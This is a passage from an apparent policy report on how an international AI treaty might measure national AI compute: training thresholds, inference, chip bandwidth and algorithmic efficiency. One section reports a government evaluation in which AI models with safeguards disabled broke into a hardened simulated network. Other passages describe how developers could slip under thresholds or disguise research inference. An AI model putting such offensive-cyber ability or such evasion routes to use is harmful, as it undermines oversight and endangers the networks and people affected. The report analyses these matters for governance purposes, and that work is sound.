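| Number of runs above 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 75% |
| Frontier compute above 10^26 FLOP | 64% | 36% |
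| Total compute | 46% | 54% |

Country B ranks first by number of runs and by total compute, but Country A ranks first by frontier compute. The shares also depend on the threshold. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Country B would drop out of the first two rows. At 10^25 FLOP, every run would count, so frontier compute would equal total compute and Country A's share of the runs would fall to 15%.

Thresholds also give developers a reason to keep training runs just below them. If Country B's developers cut each of their three large runs by a third, to 10^26 FLOP, its frontier compute would fall to zero, but its total compute would fall by only 14%. A treaty could soften this effect by counting only the part of each run above the threshold, much as income tax applies the top rate only to income in the top bracket.

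Total compute has no such cutoff, but measuring it requires data on very many small runs. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable enough for its main dataset. With a high threshold, inspectors would have far fewer runs to check.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below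 the threshold as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*).

These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers, wherever they are based, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

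The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Parties to a treaty would have the same motive as France and Germany to seek a threshold just above their own companies' training runs.

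California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on such a model before releasing it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

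The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, proposes much lower limits in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. Owners of small unmonitored clusters could therefore break the approval rule but would struggle to do enough training to break the ban.

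The draft justifies its low limits on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale models become particularly dangerous, and that too high a limit could be disastrous. Those limits would have outlawed all 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, as well as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the same plan would ban clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, and regulate those faster than 10^18 FLOP per second.

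| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published reports, incident reports, and risk plans from large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposed |
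| The same | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Ban | Proposed |
| The same | 16 H100-equivalents | Monitored site | Proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Proposed |

None of these rules adds up a country's training runs, but if they were applied to countries, they would give very different results. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, China had 12% of the models above 10^25 FLOP and 7% of their estimated compute. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. Both were American, so China's share of both models and compute would have been zero under that threshold.

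### The 2024 debate over thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for thresholds. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that developers can easily calculate it before training. A threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given training method, using less compute generally yields a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. They estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in computing time and one of 10^25 about $7 million.

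Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve evaluation. The evaluation results would then determine what safeguards the developer needed. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

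Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another number. Problems such as toxic text and leaks of private data already occurred in models far below both thresholds. She also warned that the rules were too vague about which operations count, which left loopholes.

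Hooker's main evidence was that small models increasingly beat large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute did better, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

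Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay raised relevant problems but misrepresented how existing rules used their thresholds. The two sides agreed more than this exchange suggests. Heim and Koessler also called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Hooker accepted some use of thresholds, and proposed one that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures of performance.

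Later work has strengthened some of Hooker's objections. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold can match one above it if users let it compute longer before answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold a less reliable guide to capability. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below the EU's threshold, while Inflection-2, a much weaker model from 2023, reaches it.

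Defenders of thresholds have answered mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents thresholds as triggers for scrutiny, much as Heim and Koessler did. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that compute is a crude proxy but argues that without a threshold, start-ups would have to test models very unlikely to be dangerous. It favours a slowly rising threshold, so only a few of the largest developers have to comply.

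This defence supports using a threshold as a filter, but it gives little support to either of the two formulas that rely on one. Unless the parties added an evaluation or a way to contest the count, as the EU has done, a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would raise its country's figure, and a dangerous model trained with less would not.

### Forecasts and counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes, based on past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expected the number of such models added each year to keep rising.

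Epoch AI's forecast from May 2025 starts from the largest training run. It multiplies spending on hardware by computing power per dollar and by the length of the run, so the compute used in the largest run grows about 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. It then draws the sizes of the other notable models from their historical distribution relative to the largest. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the forecasts are 235, 61 and 528, in the same order.

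The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is roughly compatible with Kumar and Manning's range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023, so developers had released about 15 a year. Reaching 103 would take about 20 a year from mid-2025, and reaching 306 would take about 78. If all 22 uncertain models were above the threshold, about 14 a year would be enough to reach 103.

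The available evidence suggests that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. Epoch's mid-2025 list had two such models, and Grok 4 became the third in July. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models did not exceed the threshold. OpenAI and Google could have passed it many times without disclosing it, so it is impossible to tell whether the true number is closer to 10 or 30.

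A treaty that used the number of training runs would also have to count each base model only once, as Epoch AI does. If each later version counted separately, a country could raise its count with very little extra compute.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A fixed threshold catches more models every year, whereas a relative one rises with the frontier:

T = r × compute of the largest run to date,

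where r is a fraction that the parties choose. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at one tenth of the largest run. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would pass it from 2025 to 2028. Inspectors could plan for a workload that stable. It depends on how many companies keep up with the leader, however, and Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 notable models a year above one tenth of the largest run to 56.

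In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute, according to Kumar and Manning. A threshold of one tenth of the largest model's compute would therefore have left out only about 10% of the world total, but that 10% could include all of one country's training runs.

If a measure counted only training runs that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, China's share would probably have fallen to zero in 2025 because of a run in the United States. Before Grok-3, the largest run with an estimate in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, above the estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for the largest Chinese model in the list, Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. But Epoch AI inferred that estimate from benchmark scores, so the model's actual compute could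 have been above the threshold.

A relative threshold also requires the parties to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. More fundamentally, a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. If a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP produced a model that could help design a pathogen in 2024, that model could still do so after the larger Grok-3 was trained. Relative thresholds therefore suit risks that come from being first, such as new abilities for which nobody has prepared defences, but are a poor fit for dangers that remain the same as larger models appear.

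### How risk grows with scale

Each of the three formulas implies a different relationship between a training run's compute and its risk. Counting runs treats every run above the threshold as equally dangerous and every other run as harmless. Counting frontier compute also treats smaller runs as harmless, but makes risk proportional to compute for runs above the threshold. Counting total compute makes risk proportional to compute for runs of every size.

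A simple way to compare these assumptions is to write

risk of a run = k × C^p,

where k is a constant, and to assume that the risks of separate runs add up. The exponent p describes the steepness of the curve. If p is 1, ten runs of 10^25 FLOP are as risky as one of 10^26. If p is 2, the single large run is ten times as risky as the ten smaller ones together. The table applies three exponents to the two invented countries and to the 25 models for which Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives an estimate.

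| Exponent p | Effect of doubling a run's compute | Country A | Country B | China, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the risk | 23% | 77% | 12% |
| 1 | Twice the risk | 46% | 54% | 7% |
| 2 | Four times the risk | 89% | 11% | Under 1% |

Country A overtakes Country B when the exponent p is about 1.06, which no evidence about AI risk could distinguish from 1. With an exponent of 2, Grok-3 alone would account for 82% of the risk from the 25 models. If the curve is steep, a treaty could therefore ignore small runs, because they add very little to the risk. If the curve is close to proportional, leaving them out would understate the contribution of a country with many medium-sized models.

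No study appears to have measured how risk changes with compute, and the indirect evidence is mixed. According to the scaling laws, each additional unit of compute reduces prediction error by less than the one before. If risk rose in step with the fall in prediction error, it would grow much more slowly than compute.

Particular abilities can appear more suddenly, although Heim and Koessler note that some of the jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve. If help with designing a pathogen followed such a curve, the risk from it would be close to zero below some level of compute and would rise steeply around that level. That would support a compute threshold for pathogen design, but the threshold for cyberattacks could be at a different level.

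The harms that Hooker describes in smaller models are a reason to count all compute, since they occur at every scale and many models can each add to them. They are mostly less severe than the catastrophes that an AI treaty would aim to prevent. For those catastrophes, the argument for a steep curve is that the largest runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about future models. Attackers' skill and the quality of society's defences also affect the risk, as Heim and Koessler point out, and neither depends on the size of a training run.

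The choice between the formulas therefore depends largely on which errors the parties prefer. A high threshold could miss dangerous models just below it, while total compute counts a great deal of harmless work toward a country's duties. The United States and China would probably disagree, because a steep curve or a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have assigned nearly all the duties to the United States in mid-2025. So the United States would have reason to prefer total compute and China a high threshold.

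## Whether to count compute used to run models

A measure of training runs leaves out the compute used to run a model once it is finished, but a finished model can do no harm until somebody runs it. Running models, known as inference, also occupies a large share of the world's AI chips. A treaty based on training runs would not count inference, while one based on chips would include it without separating it from other uses.

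### How inference adds to risk

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more compute on each task. The model may write a long chain of reasoning, attempt a problem many times or combine the answers from several attempts. According to *Beyond Training*, this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run.

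Ord gives a rule of thumb for the effect, measured in powers of ten:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and runs it with 10,000 (10^4) times the normal amount of inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than Grok 4's training compute, but the model's actual training compute would be well below the EU's threshold.

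The rule does not always hold. Ord notes that with many techniques, more inference stops helping past a certain point, though developers have been quick to raise these limits. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, benefit most. Breaking into a computer network also has a checkable result, so it is a likely candidate for large gains.

Inference compute also limits the total work a model can do. By one estimate that Ord cites, the chips that trained a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A need for heavy inference would therefore make the first very capable systems scarcer and more expensive. This protection may not last long. If the world's capacity to run AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about 100-fold in three years.

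Two states with the same model but different numbers of chips could do very different amounts of research, surveillance or hacking with it. A country's total compute therefore still matters when its rivals have equally good models, as RAND argues about the American lead over China.

Finally, developers can use inference to produce training data for the next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it play much better than it did without searching. DeepMind then trained the program to predict the results of these searches, which improved its play without search, and repeated the process over 4.9 million games. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language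 models, but it could also stall quickly, need years of engineering or work only in some fields, such as mathematics and programming.

Ord wrote in early 2025, after reports that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Grok 4's training run later that year was the largest known, so growth in inference did not simply replace growth in training. But most of Anthropic's 2026 runs were smaller, which fits his argument better.

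### How developers divide their compute

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. Inference has therefore used as much compute as the final training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. With Ord's round figures of 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, that takes 30 billion answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that in a month.

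Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024. That was about four times the cost of its final training runs, but less than half the $5 billion it spent on all research compute. Ord's remark that deployment usually takes more compute than training is consistent with these estimates if "training" excludes experiments.

Since then, long tasks by AI agents, which work through many steps and call on other software, have come to dominate the traffic of commercial services, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The paper also reports that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. These findings show what customers use inference for, but not whether inference now uses more compute than research.

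The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than it was. When developers train a reasoning model, they typically have it attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust its weights to favour the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference done for the purpose of training. Two developers with the same chips and methods could report quite different splits between training and inference if only one counted this work as inference. Anthropic now publishes a breakdown of its compute, but under a treaty, every large developer would need to use the same definitions.

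### An attack that costs $168

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

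At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed, $168 would pay for 84 hours on one H100. The actual amount of compute could be higher or lower, depending on OpenAI's prices and costs. The United States had roughly 11.5 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 (72% of 16 million). 84 chip-hours is less than a billionth of what those chips could supply in a year, and a million such attacks would use less than 0.1% of that annual supply.

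Even a perfectly measured national inference total would therefore not have revealed the attack or shown which countries could carry one out. A thousand H100s could in theory make about 100,000 such attempts a year. A great many countries have that many chips, but they would lack access to the model without its safeguards.

The total would have given little warning that the ability was coming, either. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network. At its usual growth rate, the world's chip stock would have only a little more than doubled between April and December. Tests of the new models revealed a change that a chip count would have missed.

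An inference total would be more informative about dangers that require a lot of computing, such as a state replacing much of its research workforce with AI agents. Running a million agents continuously could occupy a noticeable share of a country's chips, so the total would at least put an upper bound on estimates of the size of such an effort.

### Why inference needs a different unit

Counting inference in FLOP can be misleading because a chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) explains that a language model answers in two phases. It first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, and the chip's calculating speed usually limits how fast this goes. It then writes the answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token, so the usual limit in this phase is memory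 bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second.

Consider a model with 37 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching all the weights takes

(37 × 10^9 bytes) ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 11 milliseconds.

The calculations for one token take less than 0.04 milliseconds at the chip's top 8-bit speed, about 300 times less than fetching the model's weights from memory. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. But the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation. Agents produce very long records, so memory speed can remain the limit even on a busy chip.

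Two chips with the same processor can therefore differ in their capacity for inference. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more advanced memory, in six stacks instead of five, and IFP notes that this makes it better at inference. The table compares the published specifications of several chips.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Bandwidth relative to an H100 | Processing speed relative to an H100 |
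|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The H20 shows how much this matters for China. It is much slower than the H100 but has more bandwidth. China imported almost 1.5 million H20s, which together equal about 220,000 H100s in processing speed but about 1.75 million in bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. China's H20s would account for about 8% of that, but only about 1% of the world's processing speed.

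Pilz and Khan compared hosted and used compute for whole countries, and also compared the leading developers in the United States and China. The American developers lead by about 10 to 1 in processing speed but 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth. If the two groups split a bill in proportion to these figures, the Chinese developers would pay 9% based on speed or 14% based on bandwidth.

Bandwidth is reasonably easy to estimate, since analysts can multiply the number of chips shipped by each chip's published bandwidth. The main difficulty Epoch AI reports is that Nvidia combines H100 and H200 sales in its accounts, so the analysts had to model the shift from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

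### The Inference Performance Index

The links between chips are another limit, because large models need several chips and slow links reduce the speed of the whole group. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for processing speed, memory and the links between chips. Its unit is the GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

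The index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for running AI agents, whereas a count of 8-bit operations per second would rate it at only 2.5 times, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Part of the advantage comes from linking 72 chips closely together. Chips of the same generation in groups of eight have about half the capacity per chip, which would still be 13 times an H100's.

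Measuring chips by bandwidth instead of processing speed narrows the American lead, but using the index might widen it again. A country with a million H100s would have four times the processing speed of a country with 100,000 GB300s, but the second country would have two and a half times the inference capacity on the index. Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI processing speed at the end of 2025, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Most of the largest known buyers are American, so an index that favours these chips would probably raise the United States' share of measured capacity, and with it the country's share of the duties.

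The index follows useful work more closely than bandwidth does, but it would be harder to put into a treaty. Bandwidth is a property of the chip, whereas the index depends on a model of typical agent work, and the capacity of real systems varies with how their operators run them. Nexithon Technologies describes a November benchmark in which a new 72-chip Nvidia system handling 1,536 requests at once produced about 49,000 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to about 800. The parties would have to agree on what speed counts as usable before they could say how much capacity a country has.

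Changes to the surrounding equipment can also affect how much chips produce. In an eight-hour test by the companies WEKA and Nebius, adding shared storage for earlier calculations raised the output of eight Nvidia B300 chips 3.7-fold. Without that storage, 60% of the computation used to read prompts went to redoing earlier calculations. A count of operations would have included this repetition and overstated how much useful work the less efficient system did.

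### Objections to counting inference

Most inference is harmless work such as recommending videos, translating emails and correcting code, and a treaty that counted all of it would give a country more duties for having a larger digital economy. Much training is harmless too, but there are far fewer large training runs than inference requests, so inspectors could examine the runs one at a time. They could not do that with billions of conversations, and governments would be unlikely to want them to read the conversations.

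Users are also spread over many countries, and American data centres help Chinese models reach them, as Bresnick complains. If a Brazilian company used an American data centre to run a Chinese model, each of the three governments could plausibly say that another was responsible. Ord's argument somewhat supports attributing the compute to the user's country. If a model with published weights becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, whoever pays for that inference contributes much of the danger.

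The same chips can also switch between tasks. A data centre might answer customers during the day and train a model at night, so inspectors who visited once would learn little about its overall use. Training usually involves heavy traffic between many chips, which could help inspectors recognise it. But a developer running a model to generate training data would produce traffic much like that of a commercial service. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many small sites, so monitoring only the largest sites would miss more of it.

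### What a treaty could count

Counting every AI chip would avoid having to separate training from inference. Inspectors would only have to establish which chips a country had, and the total would reflect the country's ability to switch from harmless to dangerous work. This is the most practical choice if the duties concern inspections or shared costs. However, it would treat chips running a recommender system the same as chips running a team of AI hackers, and the parties would still have to choose between processing speed and memory bandwidth as the unit. They could average a country's shares under the two units, though the weights would be a political compromise.

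The parties could instead count only inference by frontier models. This would exclude most advertising and much ordinary business software. If the five leading American developers had divided their compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, serving customers would have taken about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the world's working stock. Inspectors could begin with the records of a few companies, but these would not cover models with published weights, which anyone can run on their own chips.

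A definition of frontier models based only on training compute would also miss smaller models that reason for a long time. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but points out that this would complicate the rule and make its boundaries less clear.

A narrower measure would count only inference used for AI research: generating training data, running agents that write training software, and testing new methods. This is the inference most likely to speed up the development of more dangerous systems. The company logs that Dean and Larsen propose would be suitable records for it. For an agreement to slow AI development, this measure would be much more relevant than a count of all chips. It would not cover the $168 attack, which involved no AI research, so the parties would need separate rules for testing models and controlling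 access to them.

A developer could also easily move research inference into its commercial service. It could let a friendly start-up rent its best model through that service and use it to design training methods. The developer's log would list the start-up as a paying customer, and auditors would have to examine the start-up's work to find out that it was research.

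## How better algorithms weaken compute measures

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. A threshold that catches dangerous models today will therefore miss equally capable ones in a few years, and a country could train better models without adding any chips. Researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. They often express improvements as effective compute:

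effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

If developers now need a third as much compute as in the base year to reach the same performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Much of this gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

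A common estimate is that efficiency in pre-training, the first stage of training, improves about threefold a year. At that rate,

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ 3^t.

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and a tenth of the original amount after 2.1 years. A 100-day run at 40% of peak speed would need about 29,000 H100s today and 3,300 in two years.

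### How analysts measure the gains

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to data on hundreds of models, allowing each parameter and each token of training data to count for more in later years. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). An earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), found a similar halving time of about nine months.

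Analysts can also choose one level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. These lines are often based on a few models, and Ho mentions one that implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. The error bars on the estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

Both methods need each model's training compute, ability and release date. Developers often withhold training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Ho's statistical method also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is especially a problem for a treaty, because the parties would want to know whether Chinese developers were more efficient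 than American ones.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what customers pay to run open models at a given benchmark score, rather than training compute. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it also finds improvement of about threefold a year. This agreement is only weak support, since the costs of running and training a model can fall at different rates.

### Gains that depend on scale

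Ho's earlier estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the innovations behind this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that others they could not test cut it by a further factor of less than 10.

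They then trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today, and its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated that, at the scale of 2023, switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Together, these changes reduced it about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

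These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. The direction of the finding is more secure than the multipliers, and it changes what a yearly rate of improvement means. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old improvement can look like a steady flow of new ones if developers keep adding compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves 63% a year when compared with the LSTM but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

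If gains depend on scale, the countries with the most compute benefit most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula,

ability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T,

where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose the United States trains with 10 units of compute and China with 1. If A is 1, the American lead in ability is 10 to 1. If A is 10, it is 100 to 1, because China lacks the compute to exploit the better algorithms. A compute share would then understate the American lead. But the same work suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Developers short of chips have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale.

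### Gains after pre-training

Most of these estimates leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, use software and follow instructions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a finding that, on some benchmarks, the move to reasoning models was as big an improvement as the Transformer. In February 2026, Ho's best guess for all stages of training together was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he said the guess might change from day to day.

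The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. Its headline rate is an average over several levels of ability, with weights the author chose by judgement.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 | Compute needed after two years |
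|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI (Ho), all training | 10-fold | 1 year | 10^24 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 |

### How far Chinese models trail

Comparing Chinese and American developers helps test how well compute predicts results. American developers have roughly ten times as much compute, yet Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, which lets researchers compare ability with training compute.

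| Model | Country | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok-3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

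DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok-3 with about 1% of the training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave an even higher estimate of Grok-3's training compute, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. R1 is a reasoning model, so part of its score comes from the compute it uses while answering. But GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with an eighth of the compute, although the figures for both models are speculative. The compute used in a single training run is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability, even within one country.

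Government testers have measured the lag several times in 2026. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched a model only four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), that estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was longer for extended attacks on simulated networks.

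The most recent measurements, which also concern hacking, put Chinese models five to seven months behind American ones. A November report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

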